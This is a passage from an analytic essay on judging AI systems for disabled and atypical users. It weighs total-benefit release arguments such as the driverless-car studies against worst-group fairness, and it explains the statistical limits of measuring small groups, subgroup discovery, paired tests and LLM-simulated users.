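But there are always more hard cases. Her centre has the design team ask "who is still missing?" at every round, and it regards the process as endless. Asking this is a good habit for a team that will keep improving a product for years, but it doesn't help a developer decide when the product is good enough to release. Requiring that no one be missing before release would block every product.

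The Inclusive Design Research Centre warns of a false sense of progress, in which an organisation assumes that a tool has solved the problem and cuts its human support, although the tool doesn't work for everybody. A speech recogniser that helps most people with impaired speech could leave the rest worse off than before if the company closed its staffed phone line. Partly for this reason, the centre wants organisations to keep a human alternative open wherever they use AI.

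The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends reporting accuracy for the worst-served subgroup alongside the average. It also considers separate assessments for disabled people insufficient, because remedies based on data repeat the problem of statistical discrimination. The two positions are compatible if a bad subgroup score counts as evidence of harm, but a good one doesn't prove that everyone in the subgroup is safe.

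Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal scores across groups are an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real inequalities between those groups, even if the data represent each group properly.

### The curb-cut effect

Advocates of universal and inclusive design often promise that designing for the margins will benefit everyone. They call this the *curb-cut effect*, after the small ramps that let wheelchair users move between the sidewalk and the road. DO-IT, a centre at the University of Washington, lists skateboarders, parents with strollers and delivery workers with carts among the ramps' other users. Such uses are easy to see on a city street, but the list doesn't measure how much these people benefit.

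Writers quote a Florida study that, according to ArchDaily, found that nine out of ten "unencumbered pedestrians" went out of their way to use a kerb ramp. This report is second-hand, and the finding shows a preference more than a large benefit, since these people could easily have stepped off a kerb a few inches high. For wheelchair users, a missing ramp can make the crossing dangerous or impossible.

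The evidence for captions is much stronger. Morton Ann Gernsbacher's review *Video Captions Benefit Everyone* (2015) draws on more than 100 studies in which captions improved how well people understood, attended to or remembered a video. Captions particularly helped people watching in a second language, people learning to read, and deaf people. The "everyone" in the title is an exaggeration, but viewers who find captions distracting can usually turn them off.

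Designing AI for atypical users sometimes benefits everyone, but developers shouldn't count on it. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recogniser on impaired speech, even the speakers who were easiest to recognise benefited slightly. But in the tasks that Sagawa and colleagues studied, training models to do better on the worst-performing group lowered average accuracy.

Treviranus makes the more ambitious claim that systems built around unusual cases cope better with noise, risk and surprise. This is plausible for driving, where a model that has learned to track how an unusual pedestrian moves might also do better with a child on a scooter. But she argues mostly from general principles and doesn't compare two systems.

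Relying on this argument is also risky. If the reason to build ramps is that parents with strollers like them, developers have less reason to build something that only a few people will ever need. A speech model tuned to Paulo Condado's voice is worth having even though it is useless to almost everybody else.

### When one person's access is another's barrier

A design that helps one group of disabled people can create a hazard for another. A wheelchair user needs the kerb to come down to the level of the road, but a blind person with a long cane or a guide dog may rely on the same kerb to tell where the sidewalk ends. In Inclusive Public Space's *Key Findings*, from a project at the University of Leeds, pedestrians complained that dropped kerbs were sometimes missing or blocked, and that kerbs were sometimes so low that blind people could walk into the road without realising.

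The usual solution is tactile paving, a patch of bumps that blind people can feel underfoot or with a cane. The bumps give the warning that the step used to give, although they can be uncomfortable to roll over. A city that consulted only wheelchair users might well have missed the conflict and lowered every kerb without adding the bumps.

Chatbots have a similar problem with the length of their answers. A blind man who asks about a photograph of his living room may want every detail, since he can't look at it himself. Someone with dyslexia or a brain injury may give up on the same description after the second paragraph. A developer who tunes the model to one length for everybody will make it worse for one of these users, and the average rating might not change.

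Treviranus's image of the digital door is a good reply to this, because software can easily resolve many conflicts between users' needs that are hard to resolve in a building. The chatbot can remember that one user wants full descriptions and the other wants three sentences, so neither loses anything. A voice assistant can wait ten seconds for a person with aphasia and one second for somebody in a hurry.

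However, people have to find settings before they can use them, and those who most need a shorter answer may be the least able to work through a long menu. Many users will never change the default, so the developer still has to choose one. Settings also make testing harder, because even ten settings with three options each produce 59,049 combinations, too many for anyone to check. A sensible tester would try the defaults and the profiles that disabled people actually use, but would miss some faults in the rest.

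A person may also have conflicting needs. Someone who is both blind and dyslexic might want a detailed answer but struggle with its length. A chatbot could give a short summary first and add details on request, which would probably suit many other people too.

Settings also cannot resolve a conflict over something people share. A delivery robot that beeps as it moves would warn a blind pedestrian but might be unbearable for an autistic person with sensitive hearing, and both may be on the same sidewalk. Involving both of them in the design would reveal the problem early, perhaps early enough to find a solution that works for both, comparable to tactile paving. If there isn't one, somebody still has to decide whose need comes first.

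## Judging a system by its total benefit

Utilitarians would settle such conflicts by choosing whatever produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. For AI, this means releasing a system if that does more good than the alternatives, such as waiting another year, and then fixing failures as they are discovered.

An aggregate score counts every failure the same, so it doesn't measure total benefit. A failed voice command may delay one person by three seconds and leave another unable to call for help, and a utilitarian would count the second failure as much worse. So a utilitarian might well prefer Model B, the imaginary voice assistant with the lower average but the better worst-group score.

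Companies often act on a rough version of this argument by releasing a product that works for most people and fixing it as complaints arrive. The few people who defend the argument in print mostly write about driverless cars, and they argue against waiting for near-perfect ones. They don't discuss what to do about a car that is safer on average but more dangerous for disabled people.

### The cost of waiting

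In 2016, after a year in which 35,200 people had died on American roads, the head of the US road safety regulator, Mark Rosekind, asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND tried to answer him. They modelled 500 possible futures, including these two.

| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
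|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless share of miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves 520,000 more lives in this comparison, mainly because the cars start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner. It also saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures. Kalra nevertheless thought the best time was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", since one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. (Her husband had co-founded a robotics company that makes driverless vehicles. RAND states that this had no influence on the work.)

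A system's total benefit depends little on what happens to small groups. *Disabled People Are Dying in America's Crosswalks* (Streetsblog USA, 2024) cites a Georgetown University study that found 528 deaths of pedestrians using wheelchairs between 2006 and 2012, or about 75 a year. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so self-driving cars that cut deaths by a tenth could save some 3,700 lives a year if they did all the driving. If the same cars killed twice as many wheelchair users as human drivers do, they would still save more than 3,600 lives a year.

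A utilitarian would release those driverless cars, and it is hard to call that callous when the alternative is thousands more deaths. But most of the people who bear the extra risk don't get to choose it, and somebody in a wheelchair can't avoid it by refusing to ride in one.

### Waymo's record

The driverless cars now on the road are much more than "slightly safer" than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, while its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the estimate for human drivers was 93, and Waymo's cars had 7.

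Waymo uses police records from the same areas to estimate what human drivers would have done. It adjusts them for the roughly one third of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the result. The Institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million earlier miles. The Institute couldn't do the same analysis for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage.

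In response to that study, GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) said that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard". GHSA represents the states' highway safety offices, so this is about as close as officials come to endorsing the total-benefit view. Waymo also cites the RAND research to argue against waiting for perfection. When its cars were driving four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days, so a year's pause would have meant about 45 more such crashes. But Waymo doesn't treat a good average as sufficient for release, and has a separate process meant to establish that each new version poses no unreasonable risk.

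### Seven injured pedestrians

We can infer something about disabled pedestrians from the 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, but how much depends on the size of the group. Waymo doesn't report how many of the seven crashes involved a disabled person. In the worst case, all of them did, and the table shows what that would mean for groups of different sizes.

| Group's share of pedestrian crashes with human drivers | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's crash rate for the group if it accounted for all seven |
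|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.6 | 62% lower than human drivers' |
| 7.5% | 7 | The same |
| 1% | 0.93 | 7.5 times as high |

So Waymo's cars have probably made streets safer for any group that makes up a fifth of injured pedestrians, as older people might if defined broadly. But for a group that makes up 1%, the cars could be far safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous without changing the published total.

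Even knowing that none of the seven used a wheelchair, for example, wouldn't tell us whether the fleet is safer than human drivers for wheelchair users. If wheelchair users are 1% of injured pedestrians, human drivers would have had a 39% chance of injuring none of them over this distance. A fleet twice as dangerous to them as human drivers would still have had a 16% chance.

Better statistics would need a crash rate for human drivers as a comparison, and American police don't have to record a pedestrian's disability. Streetsblog USA points out that no public agency specifically tracks the deaths and injuries of disabled pedestrians. Even the Georgetown figure is an estimate, made by comparing two incomplete lists of deaths to work out how many were missing from both. Waymo's sensors record its crashes in detail, but the company concedes that the limited data on human drivers restrict what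 it can compare.

Surveys could fill part of the gap. TransportXtra describes a British analysis that used a survey in which 147,185 adults reported any road accidents from the previous three years, so the survey didn't depend on police or hospital records.

There are reasons to expect differences between groups. University of Maryland researchers told their university's newspaper that driverless cars lack "solid data" on how blind pedestrians move, for example when they use a cane to feel for the kerb (Ionescu, 2025, *Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer for Blind Pedestrians*). The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB, 2026) notes that official safety advice tells pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers, which many blind people can't do, and wants research on how driverless cars could communicate with pedestrians. But human drivers set a low standard. The Georgetown study put a wheelchair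 user's risk of dying at about 36% above that of a pedestrian on foot.

### Repairing failures after release

The plan to repair failures later has an advantage for atypical users, because developers who wait for a complete test set may never get one. A trial with 1,000 people may include nobody who travels backwards in a wheelchair, but a service with ten million customers will have many unusual users, and its developers can learn from them.

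Repairs don't always work, though. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones after similar incidents led to restrictions and corrective changes in May.

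Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so this decision doesn't contradict it. But the decision shows that a company can fail to fix a known fault even while a regulator is watching. Construction zones are common, so Waymo had a strong reason to fix this fault. A fault that affects only a few hundred people might get much less attention.

The total-benefit rule can give such a repair low priority. Suppose a company can either fix a fault that wastes 100 hours a year for each of 500 disabled users, or save each of its ten million users one minute a year. The first project saves 50,000 hours a year and the second about 167,000. If an hour counts the same whoever gains it, the company should do the second project first, and a similar project may delay the repair again next year. A utilitarian could reply that shutting one person out for 100 hours is worse than taking the same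 total time from thousands of people who won't notice the loss. That is reasonable, but few companies measure harm this carefully.

Disability advocates have reason to distrust promises to fix problems later. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF, 2025) doesn't believe that driverless-car companies will provide accessibility unless the law requires it.

### A captioning tool that fails one group of speakers

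The case for total benefit is stronger when the people who would lose from a delay are also disabled. Suppose a university has 1,000 hours of uncaptioned lectures a week that deaf students would like to follow. A new tool would caption them with the following accuracy:

| Lecturers | Hours a week | Words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speech | 980 | 95% |
| Severe dysarthria | 20 | 55% |

A deployment gate that required 80% for every group of speakers would block the tool. The deaf students would lose 980 hours of good captions to avoid 20 hours of bad ones, and the lecturers with dysarthria would gain nothing. Someone judging by total benefit would release the tool immediately.

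A supporter of the gate could reply that the floor should be whatever each group has without the tool. The 20 hours have no captions now, so the tool would pass as long as bad captions are better than none. They might not be, because a deaf student won't notice if the tool drops the word "not" from a warning about a drug. The floor therefore has to be based on what happens to people instead of on accuracy, since any accuracy above zero looks better than no captions.

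This floor is more useful if those 20 hours already have a human captioner who has learned to understand the lecturers. If a university replaced the captioner with the tool, the students in those lectures would be worse off, which would violate the floor. But the university could keep the captioner for those 20 hours and use the tool for the other 980, which is better than either blocking the tool or using it everywhere.

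Deaf people have complained that automatic captions displace better ones. In 2016 the deaf YouTuber Rikki Poynter started the #NoMoreCRAPtions campaign, which urged video makers to write proper captions instead of relying on YouTube's automatic ones.

The main weakness of this floor is that it can be very low for people whom existing services serve badly. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that, as of 2023, about half of wheelchair users' ride-hailing requests went unanswered. A driverless service that answered 55% of them would pass, however well it served everyone else. The floor is therefore a good test of whether a new system does harm, but not of whether it is good enough.

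### When caution costs blind people a function

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. In 2023 it began testing an OpenAI model that could describe photographs. At first the model described people's faces too, but then the descriptions stopped, and the app told users it had obscured faces for privacy reasons. OpenAI worried that the model could identify strangers without their consent or make wrong and biased claims about how people looked. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, objected that he should have the same access to this information as a sighted person.

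Many other testers asked for the function back. In September 2023 OpenAI announced that it was developing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anybody, and that it hoped eventually to let blind users identify people as sighted people do. This compromise makes sense on a total-benefit view, because describing someone's smile helps a blind person a lot and does very little harm to the person in the photograph, whereas an app that can name any stranger creates serious risks for everybody.

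Blind testers also knew the model made mistakes. One reported that it had very confidently described a menu item that wasn't there. The testers' enthusiasm suggests that many blind people would rather have an imperfect tool than none, but people who volunteer to test an app probably like it more than most blind people would.

Blind passengers have been similarly positive about driverless taxis. "That feeling of independence is amazing," one of them, Ruben Brunt, told EVwire, a trade newsletter. Another mentioned the risk of getting into a car with a driver she can't see. They value the service even though it costs about 30% more than a typical Uber or Lyft trip. When Waymo suspended freeway rides across the country in November, sighted customers could still drive themselves on the freeway, but blind customers had to go back to human drivers or take a slower route. The suspension may still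 have been right, since a car in a construction zone could kill somebody, but regulators should count what blind passengers lost.

### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen raised a more basic problem in his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (1979). He imagined dividing a fixed amount of income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard", who gets twice as much well-being (or "utility") as the disabled person from any given income. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. To maximise total utility, you move money to whoever would gain more from the next dollar until both would gain the same.

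Suppose there is $100 to divide between the pleasure-wizard, whose utility is the square root of their income, and the disabled person, whose utility is half the square root of theirs. The table compares this division with some others.

| Rule | Disabled person's income | Other person's income | Disabled person's utility | Other person's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | $20 | $80 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
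| Equal incomes | $50 | $50 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Equal utility | $80 | $20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The utilitarian rule gives the disabled person a quarter of what the other person gets. Sen objects that this makes the disabled person worse off twice over, because they get less benefit from each dollar and also receive fewer dollars.

Engineering time is a similar resource. If a month's work on a speech recogniser helps a person with severe dysarthria less than it helps a typical speaker, a developer who maximises total benefit will spend less time on the person who is already worse off.

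Sen's objection applies when a group is both badly off and hard to help, for instance because nobody knows how to recognise certain kinds of speech. He didn't claim that disabled people always gain less from resources, and where they gain more, utilitarianism favours them. With AI they sometimes do gain more, as they did with the speech model that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned.

### The utilitarian and prioritarian replies

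Utilitarians reply that favouring one person means neglecting another. Sen quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between people's equally urgent needs. Giving the disabled person $50 instead of $20 raises their utility by 1.3 units but lowers the other person's by 1.9. Harsanyi would ask why the smaller gain should count for more than the larger loss.

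Another reply is that cases like Sen's are unusual. An extra dollar usually does more for someone who has little, and *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality* (1979) suggests that utilitarian reasoning supports a high degree of income equality for that kind of reason. Maximising the total does lead to equality if everyone gets the same utility from the same income, but Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because it depends on people being alike. By definition, that assumption is least safe for atypical users.

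*Prioritarians* also add up benefits, but they give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit later made this view well known. How much the view helps the disabled person depends on the weight. If a benefit counts double for someone half as well off, the best division of the $100 is $50 each. If it counts four times as much, the disabled person gets about $61. If it counts much less than double, they still get less than half.

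The same weighting would change the order of repairs. If each hour saved for the 500 disabled users counted four times, fixing their fault would count as 200,000 hours, more than the 167,000 from saving everyone else a minute. The weighting would also allow the captioning tool, because the good captions go to deaf students who had none. Prioritarianism avoids the worst results of both a strict gate and an unweighted total, but somebody has to choose the weight, and a company could easily choose one that justified what it already wanted to do.

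Sen thought a fair rule could give some weight both to how badly off people are and to how much they would gain. He also rejected the opposite extreme of always favouring the worst-off (maximin), because it gives no weight to how much others lose or how many people lose. Maximin would put a small gain for the worst-off person ahead of large losses to a billion others.

Sen also objected to measuring utility at all. A disabled person might be cheerful because of a sunny temperament or low expectations, and their level of happiness would then give them no claim to help. He proposed looking instead at "basic capabilities", meaning whether a person can do basic things such as move about or take part in community life.

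This affects how developers should read praise from disabled users. Some deaf people who tried Alexa had low expectations, and a user who expects that little might give five stars to an assistant that fails a third of the time. A better test would be whether that user can set an alarm or call for help with it. Sen admitted that deciding how much each capability should count is difficult, and thought the answer would depend on the society. A developer could still start by checking whether atypical users can complete the few tasks that people most need the product for.

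## Can atypical users be measured as groups?

To find out whether a product works for each group of users, a developer needs enough people from each group to try it. People from many atypical groups are hard to find. A score based on a few people can be badly wrong, which limits how much the developer can rely on a worst-group metric when deciding whether to release the product.

### What 18 out of 20 tells a developer

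Suppose 20 deafblind people each ask a chatbot one question and 18 get a correct answer. The score is 90%, but a different 20 people could easily have produced 80% or 100%. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time.

The textbook interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of people. Here it runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a medical model's results across groups of patients, use the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples:

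(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 18 correct out of 20, the interval is 70% to 97%. For 900 out of 1,000, it is 88% to 92%.

This matters for a deployment gate because someone has to bear the burden of proof. Suppose the floor is 85% and the developer tests 50 people from a group. If the developer must show that the whole interval is above the floor, the system needs at least 48 correct answers. If a regulator must show that the whole interval is below the floor, it can block release only if the system gets 37 or fewer right. A system that is right 90% of the time for this group would get between 38 and 47 right in about 89% of tests, so its release would usually depend on who had the burden of proof.

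### Why the worst score comes out too low

A gate based on the worst-served group acts on the lowest of several uncertain scores, and the lowest score often belongs to a group that was simply unlucky in the test. Suppose a chatbot is right exactly 90% of the time for each of ten groups, and the developer tests 50 people from each. The expected lowest score is roughly

p − c√(p(1 − p)/n)

where c depends on the number of groups and is about 1.54 for ten. This comes to 83.5%. (The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 83.1%.) The developer would therefore typically report a worst-group score more than six points below the truth, although the chatbot serves every group equally well.

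The bias grows with the number of groups. The table gives exact figures for the same chatbot, again with 50 people per group.

| Groups tested | Expected worst score | Chance that every group scores at least 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 88% |
| 5 | 84.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 27% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 7% |

So a gate that adds groups over time gets harder to pass even if the system never changes. Going from ten groups to twenty would cut a developer's chance of passing from 27% to 7%, which is a strong incentive to test fewer groups. Some of that drop may be deserved, though. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of images for testing robustness, also warns about this bias, but notes that a longer list of groups is more likely to include one that really is hard to serve.

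In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found this bias in image classifiers that give a set of possible answers, adjusted so that the set should contain the right one 90% of the time. With the same adjustment for every image, one model's sets contained the right answer for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds photographed on land.

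Adjusting each of the four groups separately closed most of that gap. The groups then averaged 90.2%, but the worst group was still between 85.6% and 88.4%, depending on the model and the images. Octadion and colleagues simulated a method that truly achieved 90% for every group, and its worst-group figures were within half a point of the real ones, so nearly all of the remaining shortfall came from reporting the lowest of four results.

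A regulator could use the same method, simulating a system that just meets the floor for every group and blocking a real system only if its results are worse than chance would explain. This is fairer to developers, but it protects the smallest groups least, because almost any score from five people could be due to chance.

Which group is worst served can also be uncertain. Marchenko and Somov repeatedly redrew the test set for their toxic-comment benchmark at random, and the group that originally scored worst did so again in fewer than half of the redrawn sets. They also looked for clear differences between prompts on one half of the data and checked whether these held on the other half. Differences in the average score held 89% of the time, but differences in the worst group's score held only 60%. A developer who relied on a single test could easily try to help the wrong group.

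### How large a group must be to prove a gap

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) includes an experiment on how often a test detects a known gap between groups. The researchers created artificial data in which a model correctly approved 85% of qualified people in the main group and 70% in a smaller one. They counted the 15-point gap as certified if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

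| Deserving people in the smaller group | Runs in which the gap was certified |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 120 | 95% |

In a related experiment, about 7% of groups with no gap were certified, so a test on five people hardly distinguishes a large gap from none. The sizes also include only people for whom yes was the correct answer, such as patients who have the disease being diagnosed. If one in ten group members has the disease, a developer needs about 1,200 members to get 120 who have it.

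Some groups are too small for any result to rule out chance as a plausible explanation. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many members of a group a system must reject to pass that threshold. If a hiring tool rejects 30% of all applicants, it would have to reject at least six out of ten from the group. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, even rejecting every member of the group is not enough unless the group has at least 35 members. At that rate, an employer with 20 deaf applicants could reject them all without failing the test.

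Even in medicine, where data are unusually plentiful, most groups are too small to measure reliably. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict which intensive-care patients will die, using records of more than 250,000 admissions, a fifth of them reserved for the final test. Only 57 of 156 groups had enough statistical power to detect a difference of the size that mattered. These included three quarters of the groups defined by one trait, such as heart disease, 31% of those defined by two traits, and none of those defined by three.

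Bonsu measured how much the two models disagreed about a group, not how badly either served it, and didn't include disability among the traits. But splitting people by several traits makes the groups smaller, whichever traits are used.

Small groups produce false alarms as well as missed problems. In Bonsu's simulations with 25 patients and no real difference between the models, the procedure reported a difference 61% of the time.

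### When the group is too small

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* advises treating an uncertified gap as unresolved rather than assuming the group is well served. The developer can then collect more data, pool similar groups, or look for evidence about how the system reaches its decisions. Bonsu adds the option of restricting the system's use until more is known.

Pooling groups is easy, but it brings back the problem with averages. Combining all the prompts in *DisaBench* would give a developer a more stable figure but hide the large difference between the vision and learning categories.

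*Hierarchical models* are a compromise, in which each group's score moves towards the average of all groups, and small groups move furthest. Suppose a speech recogniser works for 85% of disabled users on average, and the groups' true rates typically differ from that by 10 points. Ten people with a rare condition try it, and it works for six. The model's estimate for their group is

B × 60% + (1 − B) × 85%, where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

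Here τ is the 10-point spread between groups, and σ is the sampling error, about 11 points for ten people. B is therefore 0.44 and the estimate is 74%. If the recogniser had worked for 60 people out of 100, B would be 0.89 and the estimate 63%.

This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it errs most for groups that really are unlike the others, which are the ones a worst-group metric is supposed to protect. The recogniser would meet a 70% floor for users with the rare condition because it worked well for everyone else.

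Ignoring the uncertainty doesn't help these groups much either. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* trained one model to shrink every observed gap, however small the group. For the smallest groups, the gap fell by 9.0 points on the training data but only 3.7 points on new data, because the model had partly learned the quirks of a few individuals. A method that concentrated on well-supported gaps reduced it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data.

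Evidence about the process requires no statistics. It includes which information the system uses, how a disability could affect that information, and what the organisation is known to do. If a video interview tool gives points for eye contact, evaluators can see that it disadvantages blind applicants without testing it on 120 of them. This approach only works if someone can read the system's rules. A large neural network may penalise blind applicants through a combination of signals that no inspector would recognise.

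### What a larger sample can't fix

People with the same diagnosis can have very different needs. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) uses earlier measurements of 56 people with low vision, including the smallest letters each could identify on an eye chart and the smallest print in which each could read sentences. Predicting the print size from the letter size gives an average error of one and a half lines on the chart. Some people with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, can identify single letters but can't read sentences of the same size. Measuring a thousand more people would make the average for "low vision" more precise, but it would still describe many of them badly.

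Combinations of disabilities are also hard to measure as groups. Ten traits can form 120 combinations of three. If each trait affects 5% of people independently, about one person in 8,000 has any particular three, and a developer would need about 960,000 people to find 120 people with that combination. Real traits often occur together, so some combinations are more common than that. But a developer can't infer the result for a combination from the results for each trait. Captions may make a video usable for deaf people, and audio description may make it usable for blind people, but neither helps someone who is deafblind and reads Braille.

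Disaggregated evaluation also depends on people disclosing their disabilities. A job applicant who fears discrimination may leave the box blank, and an older person with poor hearing may not consider it a disability. People who disclose may have more severe impairments than those who don't, or more trust in the organisation. If the system performs differently for these two groups, results based only on those who disclose will be biased, and collecting more data in the same way will reduce random error without removing the bias.

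Even basic traits often go unreported. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 19% of the devices came with information on age groups and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity. The paper gives privacy concerns as one reason that developers collect so little about patients.

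Results for a small group can expose the people in it. Suppose an employer reports that an AI assessment failed 4 of its 12 disabled staff, and elsewhere that it failed 3 of the 11 who aren't deafblind. Anybody who knows the one deafblind employee can work out that she failed. The employer could withhold results for groups of fewer than ten, but then the smallest groups would disappear from the report. Giving the full data to an independent auditor, who publishes only a verdict, would protect employees better. They would still have to trust the auditor with their medical information, though, and the results would still have sampling error.

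### Searching for groups nobody has named

A developer can't recruit or label a group that nobody has thought of, but software can search for groups of cases on which a model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target as a set of cases whose average error exceeds the overall average by some chosen amount, and which are as similar to each other as possible. Without the similarity requirement, a random collection of mistakes would qualify.

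Bissoto and colleagues tested a model that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They sorted the test images into 15 clusters based on features extracted by this model and a general image model. The diagnostic model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded traits such as sex, age and other illnesses. Pacemakers were a distinguishing feature of one of the worst clusters, which an audit by age and sex alone would have missed.

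The range is wider partly because the clustering also used the diagnostic model's predictions. The worst cluster consisted largely of images in which the model had predicted an enlarged heart, so it contained many of the model's false alarms. Some other differences remain unexplained. For example, the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one cluster and 15% in another with similar recorded traits.

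Searches for groups with high failure rates also find groups whose rates are high only by chance. If a system fails 10% of the time for everyone and a program examines 1,000 random groups of 20 people, about 11 of them will have a failure rate of at least 30%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives the example of a set of questions, defined by three technical conditions, that a language model got wrong 95% of the time. The paper presents this set as a candidate for further testing, not a confirmed weakness.

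The simplest safeguard is to search one half of the data and test the result on the other half. Another is to require stronger evidence as more groups are tested, as Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox does. With 158 groups and an overall error rate of 5%, the most extreme result would need to have at most about a 0.03% probability of arising by chance, a threshold few small groups could reach.

*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image tasks, keeps a suspected group only if errors become steadily more common as images fit the group's description better. For instance, if a wheelchair detector does worse the darker the street, darkness is probably a real cause, whereas poor results only within one narrow band of brightness are more likely due to chance.

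None of these methods can find somebody who isn't in the data. Searching thousands of recordings of wheelchair users would reveal nothing about Treviranus's friend, who travels backwards, unless one of the recordings included someone like her.

### Recruiting people and pairing questions

Developers can recruit members of small groups deliberately and ask each of them to do more. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, had eight blind people use an AI agent that operates desktop software for them. Over three weeks, the participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, completed only 52.5% of the commands.

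If the 1,258 commands were independent, the margin of error for the success rate would be about 3 points. But they came from only eight people, each with their own habits and software. If just a tenth of the variation in success comes from differences between people, the commands provide about as much information as 76 independent ones, and the margin grows to 11 points. The study is still very useful for learning how the agent fails, since each person ran into many different problems, but it is much weaker evidence of the success rate among blind people in general.

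The people who are easiest to recruit may be unusual even within their group. The ten screen-reader users who tested *SceneScout* (2025), a tool that describes street images, all worked for one company and were probably more familiar with AI than most blind people.

Paired tests change only the user's stated need, as *AccessEval* does, and require fewer people, sometimes none. Suppose a model correctly answers 170 of 200 neutral questions and 156 of the versions that mention a disability. If a tester treats these as two separate samples, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. But suppose the model answered only the neutral version correctly in 20 pairs and only the disability version correctly in 6. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.9% of the time. Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard questions, which makes a real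 difference easier to detect.

Testing with paired questions also avoids the problems of disclosure and privacy, and it works for conditions that affect very few people. But adding "I am blind" to a question changes only the information the model has about the user. It doesn't reproduce the badly framed photograph or fragmented sentence that an actual user might send. So a model could do well on paired questions and still give poor answers to the people they describe.

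### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

Some companies have a language model play the user, which seems to solve the shortage of test participants. Chen used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to test whether such simulations behave like disabled people whose abilities researchers had already measured.

For the 56 people with low vision, Chen gave each model the person's eye-chart result, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis, then had it take a reading test as that person. The models mostly stopped reading at the letter size they had been given. None predicted a person's reading limit better than copying the eye-chart result would have, and none could reliably identify who read worse than their eye chart suggested. A simple statistical formula using the same three facts was better at identifying these people, so the facts contained useful information that the models didn't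 use.

The models also did badly at simulating colour blindness. Chen asked each one to arrange coloured caps by hue as a person with a given type of colour blindness would. Out of 60 attempts, Gemini produced the right kind of mistake 37 times, Claude 44 times and GPT-6 Sol 13 times. A textbook rule got all 60 right. When Chen changed the colours in the image instead of asking the models to answer as a colour-blind person, they scored between 54 and 59.

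Blurred photographs gave the clearest result. When Chen described blurred vision in words but supplied a sharp photograph, Gemini named 98% to 99% of the objects. When the photograph was blurred to match 20/165 eyesight, Gemini named 61%, close to the 59% that people named with the same blur. The description had no effect on any of the 14 models in this test, but the blurred images reduced accuracy in seven of them as much as they did in people.

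Developers who want to simulate a disability should therefore change the model's input instead of telling it whom to imitate. Even then, the simulation may be right only on average. Chen filtered the reading test to match each person's eyesight, and in five of seven models the average reading limit was close to the real one. But the filter predicted each individual's limit less accurately than the eye-chart result alone.

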